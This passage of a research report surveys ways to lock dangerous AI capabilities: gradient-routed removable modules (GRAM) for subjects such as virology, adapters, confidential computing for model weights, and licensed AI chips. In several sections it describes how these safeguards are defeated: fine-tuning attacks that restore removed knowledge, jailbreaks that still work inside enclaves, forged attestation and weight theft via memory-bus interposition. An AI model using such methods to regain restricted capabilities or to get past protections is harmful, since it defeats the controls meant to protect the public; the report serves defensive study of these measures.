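A developer could leave virology in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, then delete or withhold those weights for anyone without permission. REX attempted this on already trained models, but much of the knowledge stayed outside the removable experts. With gradient routing, developers choose which weights will hold the knowledge before the model learns it.

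### Choosing which weights learn from which text

A neural network learns by backpropagation. After each prediction, the training program measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Normally any training text can change any weight, so knowledge of virology spreads across the network and mixes with other knowledge.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling the backward step. Let g(v) be the correction signal that reaches some part v of the network. Their rule is

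g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every part u that v feeds into directly, and ∂u/∂v measures how strongly u responds to a change in v. The developer chooses the masks α for each kind of text. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the signal along that connection, so the text can't change the weights behind it by that path. The masks don't affect prediction, in which the whole network still takes part.

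Routing a narrow set of examples to one part of a model can concentrate a broader subject there. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of its internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. They propose that a feature in the chosen region also helps the model predict related text, which leaves less error to correct and makes training less likely to build the same feature elsewhere.

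One way to remove a skill is to add spare neurons to a model, route what it learns about the unwanted subject to them, and delete them after training. Researchers tested this on children's stories with a 28-million-parameter model that was supposed to forget any story mentioning forests, trees or woodland. When every such story had a label, filtering the labelled stories out of the training data held up best against an attacker who fine-tuned on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering, because a filter leaves every unlabelled forest story in the training data. However, the routed models did worse on other stories.

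A larger test gave a more modest result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the model generally. They repaired it with a little training on web text and then simulated an attack, though a very mild one, by fine-tuning it on just two virology examples. Afterward, the error on biology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the score barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

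*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a refined version that masks updates to the weights themselves and can do so in every layer. The paper tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper also reports that unlabelled examples of an unwanted subject mostly changed the weights set aside for that subject, which is fairly direct evidence of absorption.

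### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues built on this work in July 2026 with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In each layer, GRAM keeps the usual large block of neurons as the core and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the information entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the text determines which modules run and which weights change.

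| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always; core with probability p |
| General | Core; also one random module with probability q | Every part that runs |

Training treats everything else the subjects share, such as the attention heads, as part of the core. In the main experiment on dual-use subjects, p was 0.5 and q was 0.2, so the core also learned from about half of the virology batches. Virology papers contain plenty of ordinary English and general science that the core can use. Switching on random modules during general training trains the core to work both with and without them.

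After training, the developer removes a capability by setting its m to 0 or by deleting the module's weights, a step called ablation. Roland and colleagues call the set of capabilities that one version of the model should have a "capability profile". Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues judge their models by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare, because late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training:

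compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data, and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps it needed to reach loss ℓ. To calculate s, they fit a curve to the baseline's progress on each subject:

loss after s steps = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

Suppose that A is 7, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final virology loss is then 7 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 2.79. If a GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.99, the baseline reached that loss on the curve after about 5,000 steps. The compute ratio is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5, although the loss is only 7% higher.

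A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did halfway through training, so it still knows a fair amount of virology. The ratio of a model that never saw the subject is a better target than the ideal of 0, because a model always learns something from general text about how scientific papers read.

### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million computer-generated children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They trained a model with 26 million parameters and a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. One comparison method added adapters to a model trained only on the other 44 topics. Another was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. To attack each model, they fine-tuned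 it on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. The table shows average compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, a separate model per profile | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scored within about two points of filtering in every column, with a fifth as much training. The adapters' lower scores on removed topics are probably partly due to a weaker base model, which was also worse at general stories. Attacks reversed almost all of MaxEnt's forgetting, as they had with most of the unlearning methods tested elsewhere.

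The stories show what a module holds. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside before dawn, the GRAM model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote an equally fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

GRAM also worked with up to 20 restricted topics, though the ratios on removed topics rose slightly as the team split the same amount of restricted text among more modules.

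The team also used the stories to choose p and q. As p went from 0 to 1, the ratio on permitted topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics after an attack also rose, from 0.78 to 0.97. With p at 1, the core learns from all the restricted text, so withholding a module protects almost nothing. With q at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module on. With q at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

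### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core learned from about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens for each subject. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. The general text included papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a module couldn't score well just by learning that format.

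GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Switching a module off mainly raised the error on specialist vocabulary. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, words such as "latency" and "viral" became harder to predict, while the grammar around them stayed about as easy to predict. Setting m between 0 and 1 gave intermediate skill without changing performance on general text, so a developer could also grant partial access.

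To test whether the removal would last, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from a removed subject for up to 200 passes and recorded the lowest loss each model reached. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

This is good evidence that deleting a module removes knowledge that unlearning would only suppress, but the attack was small. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens against their filtered models, almost 600 times as many. GRAM's similarity to filtering suggests that it would also resist a longer attack fairly well, though nobody has published that test.

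Adapters performed about as well as GRAM on every measure in this experiment. The team trained a base model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter per subject with the same number of weights as a GRAM module. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, neither replacing GRAM's modules with adapters nor replacing the adapters with small blocks of neurons made much difference. The timing of the restricted weights' training seems to matter more than their shape.

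This tie gives developers a reason to consider adapters, the simpler method. An adapter can be added after the main training run, and the base model never sees the restricted text. Roland and colleagues point out that their setting favoured adapters, because each subject had little text and an adapter may be too small to absorb much more.

### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the restricted text at 1% of the general text. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell further below the ratio for virology, the one subject they kept. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models gain more from the specialist material.

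The trend is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects whose modules were removed. A 5-billion-parameter model without its virology module could know more virology than a small model that still has its module.

The larger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, partly because the attack used half a million tokens regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of each subject's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who wants a stronger model's knowledge would presumably collect more data.

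The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one run each, and GRAM's score on permitted virology at 5 billion was unexpectedly high. The team traced this to a change in how training combined updates from different batches. In the smaller runs, general text had diluted what the modules learned, so the team had shown the modules restricted text three or four times as often to compensate. The change fixed the dilution at 5 billion, but the team kept the extra repetition.

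### Combining modules and missing labels

GRAM did better than adapters in two further tests. In one, the team switched on all four modules at once, a combination the model had never met in training. The model performed the same on virology as it had with the virology module alone. Adding all four adapters at once made the model worse in every category. This is a practical advantage for GRAM, since a biosecurity laboratory might well need virology and specialised code together. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why modules combine better than adapters.

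The other test removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters treated all unlabelled text as general, so both trained the shared weights on unlabelled virology. GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on unlabelled text. After all the modules were deleted, GRAM's average compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

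Absorption would explain this. The labelled virology text makes the virology module good at virology, and the unlabelled text then mostly changes that module. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so this may be the strongest reason to prefer GRAM to a filter.

To get this result, the team had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules much smaller. They tested only the version with every module removed, so it is unclear how useful the modules would have been to an approved user. They also removed labels at random, whereas real labelling errors would probably cluster in particular kinds of document, such as forum threads that never use the technical terms. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

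### From prediction to useful skill

Every GRAM result is based on loss. Loss usually correlates with how well a model performs tasks, but predicting the next word of a virology paper is different from helping someone fix a failed experiment. Roland and colleagues didn't report scores on hazardous-biology questions like those used to test REX, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

Their models were also trained only to continue text. A commercial model goes through further training to follow instructions and behave well, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the later training included detailed answers about biology, for example, the core could learn some of what the developer had kept out of it.

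Some dangerous capabilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones. Cloud and colleagues observe that general biology contains much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon, and that a security researcher and a hacker have largely the same skills. Removing a module that held all of this knowledge would leave the model poor at biology or programming, while removing a narrower one would leave it with enough knowledge to work out part of what was removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this a deeper open problem, and it affects filtering as well.

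A user might also supply the missing knowledge. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether the method would still help once models could learn from material in the prompt or derive the missing facts themselves. The reply was that a developer hosting the model could watch for such material, and that having to supply it is still an extra obstacle for the user. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but a developer can't monitor a downloaded model, so only the obstacle remains. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could already make good use of a relevant abstract.

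### Modules for private data

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had used removable modules to control access to documents, training a separate adapter on each group of documents with the same access rules. When a user asks a question, a small program ranks the adapters by relevance and excludes those the user may not use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patient records, while the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supplies.

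Fleshman and colleagues tested the system on pages from 21 websites, with four base models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity on a restricted site's pages was between 1.9 and 4.2 with access and between 15 and 68 without it. Part of that gap may be misleading, because a user without access got the next most relevant adapter, trained on a different site, and a badly matched adapter can make a model worse than having none. Combining adapters caused problems in this system too, raising perplexity from 3.1 to 588 when the Gemma model used the two most relevant adapters instead of one.

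*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation takes a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert beside it on its own documents. The experts then join a single mixture-of-experts model, which had 37 billion parameters in the largest test. Because the public weights never change, removing an expert removes all influence of its owner's data. In GRAM, some influence may remain after a module is removed, because the core learns from some of the restricted text.

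Removing the data doesn't necessarily remove the skill, however. Shi and colleagues excluded news articles from the public model's training data, but it still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full system. The gap was much larger in mathematics, at 8.2 compared with 48.5. A developer who wanted to restrict virology capabilities this way would first have to keep them out of the public model. The same applies to AdapterSwap, whose base models had already been trained on text from the open web.

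Giving someone an expert can also reveal a little of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted their models with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many documents the models reproduced almost word for word. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert and 0.1% for a model not trained on the documents.

### What serves as the key

GRAM uses no cryptography. In a hosted service, the key is a row of ones and zeros that turns the modules on and off, which the server sets after checking the user's identity. The protection is therefore only as strong as the login system and the controls on staff. An intruder who can change the setting gets the capability, and one who copies the complete model gets every module. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could also monitor the modules, since strong activity in one would show that the model was using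 a restricted skill.

For an open release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing the weights and send the modules only to approved users, so the withheld file would act as the key. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reported in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. That month Anthropic wrote that it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

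A module used as a key is much larger than a permutation key. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight, and at 5 billion parameters a module would take about 700 megabytes. A permutation key for a 650-million-parameter model needs about 13 kilobytes. But someone who downloads the core gets no copy of the module to search for or rearrange. They would have to train the core on the subject, though the restricted text already in its training data might make this easier.

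El Feghali and colleagues raise their objection about secure delivery against AdapterSwap, FlexOlmo and similar systems, and add that combining adapters while a model is in use complicates the service. File size seems less of a problem than leaks, since companies routinely send encrypted files far larger than these modules. Anyone who obtains a leaked module can attach it to any downloaded copy of the core, and the developer can't revoke it. Encryption protects the module only until an approved laboratory decrypts it, after which an employee there could copy it.

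## Hardware that checks before it decrypts or runs a model

Confidential computing aims to let an approved laboratory run a restricted model without being able to copy it. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment. A related idea would make AI chips stop working altogether unless they regularly received a signed licence. Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, but the licensed chips are still proposals.

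### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) The design involves a model owner, a customer who sends questions, and a service provider who owns the machines, and it assumes that none of them trusts the others. It works in five steps:

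1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A loader program on the provider's machine starts an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the software inside by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
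4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights, loads the model and returns only its answers.

The provider's ordinary software carries all these messages and could copy them, but the copies would be useless to it because only the enclave has the private key that decrypts the reply in step 4.

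Anyone who has the enclave's software could reverse-engineer it, so the owner can't hide a key or any part of the model there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all the parties inspect the source code and using a reproducible build, so that each party can compile the code and check that the result matches the program in use. Without that check, whoever compiled the program could have added code that leaks the weights.

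A large model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that does this. An enclave on the main processor re-encrypts the weights for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. A designer can also attach an ordinary accelerator to the enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the main processor and the accelerator.

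### Who controls the key service

Anyone who knows a password or permutation key can open the lock it controls, but a key service releases the decryption key only to those its policy permits. The developer can remove a customer from the policy, and that customer's machines won't get the key the next time they load the model.

The policy is also a weak point, because anyone allowed to edit it can in effect decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at the company that owns the model. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage and the key that protects them, then edits the policy to grant access, without breaking the encryption or the enclave.

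Security depends partly on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but the provider could then bypass the policy. The model owner could instead run a service on its own machine, but building it securely and checking attestation documents correctly are both difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand thieves ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. This is hard to do in some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage.

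For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to load the model. This would leave an intruder fewer chances to request the key.

Several of the other listed risks come from poor maintenance. If the developer retires an enclave program because of a security flaw but leaves its measurements on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. If an enclave can run in debugging mode, an attacker can observe its operation. If an intruder has tampered with the computer that builds the enclave program, the hardware will correctly attest to a malicious program.

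The weights also exist unencrypted during training. The owner can destroy the unencrypted copy after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside a protected environment too. A thief can keep a stolen encrypted file for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### What the hardware check controls

Attested key release controls who can run the whole model and with what software. Once the key service approves an enclave, all of the model's capabilities are available, including its knowledge of virology, unless the approved software restricts them. That software could, for example, check a user's credentials before passing virology questions to the model.

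Hardware can make such a check much harder to remove. Ngo and colleagues built a signature lock for image classifiers, but an adversary with the files could remove the check and keep a working classifier. With attested key release, removing the check changes the program's measurements, so the key service withholds the key and the adversary has only an encrypted file.

The hardware does not make the check itself any better. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. If that program relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests, a jailbreak that works on an ordinary server will also work in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference program only loads and runs a model. Their threat analysis covers theft of the weights and exposure of customers'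 data, but not misuse by approved customers.

Confidential computing blocks fine-tuning, the attack that defeated most of the earlier locks, because users never hold the weights. They can fine-tune the model only if the approved program offers it. Users can still learn from the model's answers, and these designs generally don't try to prevent that.

Protecting customers' data can make misuse harder to see. In the strictest version of the design, customers encrypt their questions so that only the enclave can read them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service that works this way. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere promises neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, and that it plans to publish the serving software so auditors can confirm this. A developer using this design can't read the traffic to look for someone assembling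 a weapons project from innocent-looking questions. Any monitoring would have to happen inside the enclave, as part of the approved program.

### The cost in speed

Two teams measured how much NVIDIA's confidential mode slows a language model. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a cloud machine with one H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200s, the next generation of GPU. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result.

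| Hardware | Task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Running Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100 | Running Qwen3-30B | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Running a model | 35–39% |
| One B200, tuned software | Running a model | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | Running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | Running the same model | About 3% |
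| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The H100 paper reports larger losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal speed. Answers also took longer to start, by 22% with the smaller model and 28% with the larger.

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication between chips. The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but the main processor has to send it many small commands through an encrypted channel. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands, sending them one at a time took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. Recording the sequence in advance and sending it as a unit reduced the ratio to 1.04. Training still slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, all of it encrypted.

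A developer with good engineers can therefore run a large model confidentially with little slowdown, so speed no longer seems a strong reason to avoid it. But neither study shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds and did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

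Phones and laptops are a harder case, because their protected memory is too small for most models. In *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the device attests to the developer's server, downloads an encrypted model and receives the key inside its protected area. That area then scrambles the weights and sends them to the ordinary GPU, which computes on the scrambled version. Answers took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model, but were still 8 to 9 times faster than doing everything in protected memory. The largest model tested was GPT-2, from 2019. In some earlier systems of this kind, such as ShadowNet, attackers could infer information about the original weights from patterns in the scrambled ones. *Amulet* offers a mathematical proof that its scrambled weights don't reveal the originals.

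### How far deployment has come

Confidential mode has spread from single GPUs to entire racks. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among all its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first system to do so at that scale. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so without this encryption their data would move between chips in readable form. NVIDIA calls this its third generation of confidential computing, and its product page lists the system as in full production.

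In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for companies that want to run leading models on servers they don't own. It lets developers use dedicated machines at cloud companies or on a business's own premises, and it protects both the model and the data with hardware isolation and attestation, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

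Standards for binding a model to particular machines are less mature. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The manifest's public demonstration used made-up attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it illustrates the rules for releasing a model but doesn't test the hardware that would enforce them.

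### Side channels and trust in the chip maker

The arrangement depends on secrets staying inside the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract them. Many of their attacks use side channels, which are indirect signs of what a processor is doing, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. The main targets are Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine.

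Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists the attacks by year. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Two attacks on TDX followed in 2024. HyperTheft, also from 2024, used a side channel to extract a model's weights, the outcome a capability lock has to prevent.

The key service also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate every attestation document. If someone steals one of those keys, or if the manufacturer's own checks are faulty, a false document will look genuine. The blog lists a case from February 2025, when Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to verify microcode, the low-level instructions that control a chip. An attacker could have loaded malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that someone could plant a flaw in a supplier's product before delivery,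 and the model owner would have little means of noticing.

### Physical attacks

In autumn 2025, three sets of results showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, used small devices attached to a server's memory, which cost $50 to $1,000 according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM could read and change protected memory on Intel machines. On AMD machines, it could plant a backdoor in a protected virtual machine without raising suspicion, according to The Hacker News (2025).

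Those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to current DDR5 servers from Intel and AMD. An earlier team had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts.

Their most serious result for a capability lock was that they could forge attestation. They extracted the key that signs attestation statements from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, and could then produce valid statements for software running without protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application unprotected while it appeared to be in confidential mode. They did not report stealing a commercial model's weights, but a key service that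 relied on such statements would have sent the decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

The manufacturers do not consider this a product fault. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. SecurityWeek reports that after Battering RAM, Intel also pointed to an extra memory-encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically.

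A software update can't fix the problem. Chuang and colleagues trace it to a choice about how server processors encrypt memory, which let Intel raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The older design was more secure, but 512 megabytes would hold only about 250 million weights at two bytes each, far too few for a modern language model.

How much these attacks matter depends on who has the machine. In a well-guarded data centre, an attacker would need help from inside. KU Leuven (2025) gives maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how someone might get access. Some of the attacks, such as TEE.fail, also require control of the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). A customer running an encrypted model on its own premises has physical access, control of the operating system and as much time as it likes. Pattern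 Labs and Anthropic propose shipping restricted models to customers as one use of the hardware, but the hardware offers the least protection there. A single successful attack would also be irreversible, since the attacker could publish the decrypted weights.

The RAND report's highest security levels call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say they don't guarantee this protection for their current server products, so the facility has to provide it. Some users of trusted execution environments therefore verify that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors at known locations. These measures help, but users must again trust whoever guards the facility, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary.

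### Chips that need a signed licence

A licence requirement would restrict a chip whichever model it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three parts of such a system: a licence for a certain amount of computation, a meter that counts how much the chip has used, and a way to slow or stop the chip when it has no valid licence. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could halt dangerous AI development by declining to renew them.

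*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed hardware design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and would check for permission independently.

To renew its permission, a block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the licensing authority, which signs it with a private key if it approves. The signed nonce is the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds to a stored usage allowance a:

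a = 0 when the chip is switched on

a → a + g after a valid licence, where g is the amount granted

a → a − 1 after each operation that the block controls

When *a* reaches 0, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's results become useless. The block is designed to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each took two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new nonce of 128 random bits matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

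Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker who got past one block would gain almost nothing, because the others would still block essential operations. Altering thousands of tiny circuits without damaging the logic beside them would be far harder than defeating a single check. The blocks store only a public key, so there is no secret to extract from the chip, whereas the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had to hold a secret signing key.

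The private key becomes the main target instead. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were destroyed, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

Building the public key into the circuitry stops an attacker from replacing it, but the developer can't replace it either. That conflicts with the advice of the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack, who want signature schemes to be easy to change. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a scheme that a large quantum computer could break. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that resist quantum attacks and some that use no cryptography. For a block without cryptography, the chip and the authority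 share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 that the nonce selects. After 100 monthly licences, up to half the bits would have been revealed, and Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about a year of guessing at one attempt per second.

Most of the necessary technology already exists, including random-number generators, compact signature-checking circuits and Secure Boot, which computers use to check signed firmware. Petrie had earlier proposed a licence check in firmware, using security hardware that AI chips already have. That version could arrive sooner but would be easier to defeat physically. Petrie reports no working chip with embedded security blocks, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls research on AI chip licensing "nascent". Manufacturers would have to redesign their chips to add the blocks, which usually takes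 years, and older chips without them would remain in use long after that. A faulty block could also shut down a legitimate user's chip.

Even a finished version would be poorly suited to locking one capability. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, the scale of a large secret project, but Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips. A licensed chip would also run any model its owner chose, dangerous or not. Petrie leaves licences that permit only particular weights or approved workloads to future work, and even those would need separate software to distinguish a permitted virology question from a forbidden one.

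## Requiring several parties to approve

Petrie advises that several parties should have to cooperate to sign a chip licence. The same advice could apply to any lock with a key. If nobody can use the key alone, an attacker gains little by bribing one employee or taking over one account.

An organisation can use ordinary software that blocks an action until a second person approves it. Cryptography can enforce this requirement more strongly, because no single key holder has the information to act alone.

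### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and a company wants any two of its three directors to be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

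f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0. Each director receives the value at another point:

f(1) = 8

f(2) = 11, which leaves 0

f(3) = 14, which leaves 3

Directors 1 and 2 hold 8 and 0. The line changes by 0 − 8 = −8 between their points, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 8 gives the secret, 5. Directors 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from 0 gives −6, which equals 5 modulo 11. Directors 1 and 3 find a change of 3 − 8 = −5 over two steps. This equals 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 5 by going back one step from 8.

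A single director learns nothing. Director 1 knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope, and the company chose the slope at random. More computing power wouldn't help, because there is nothing to calculate. Real systems replace 11 with an enormous prime number p, and for a threshold of k holders they replace the line with a curve:

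f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes k points to determine such a curve, so a three-out-of-five rule uses a parabola.

### Using a key without assembling it

This scheme is weakest when the directors use the secret. They have to combine their shares, and the computer that works out the 5 then has the whole key. Anyone who controls that computer can keep a copy and use it later without the directors' approval.

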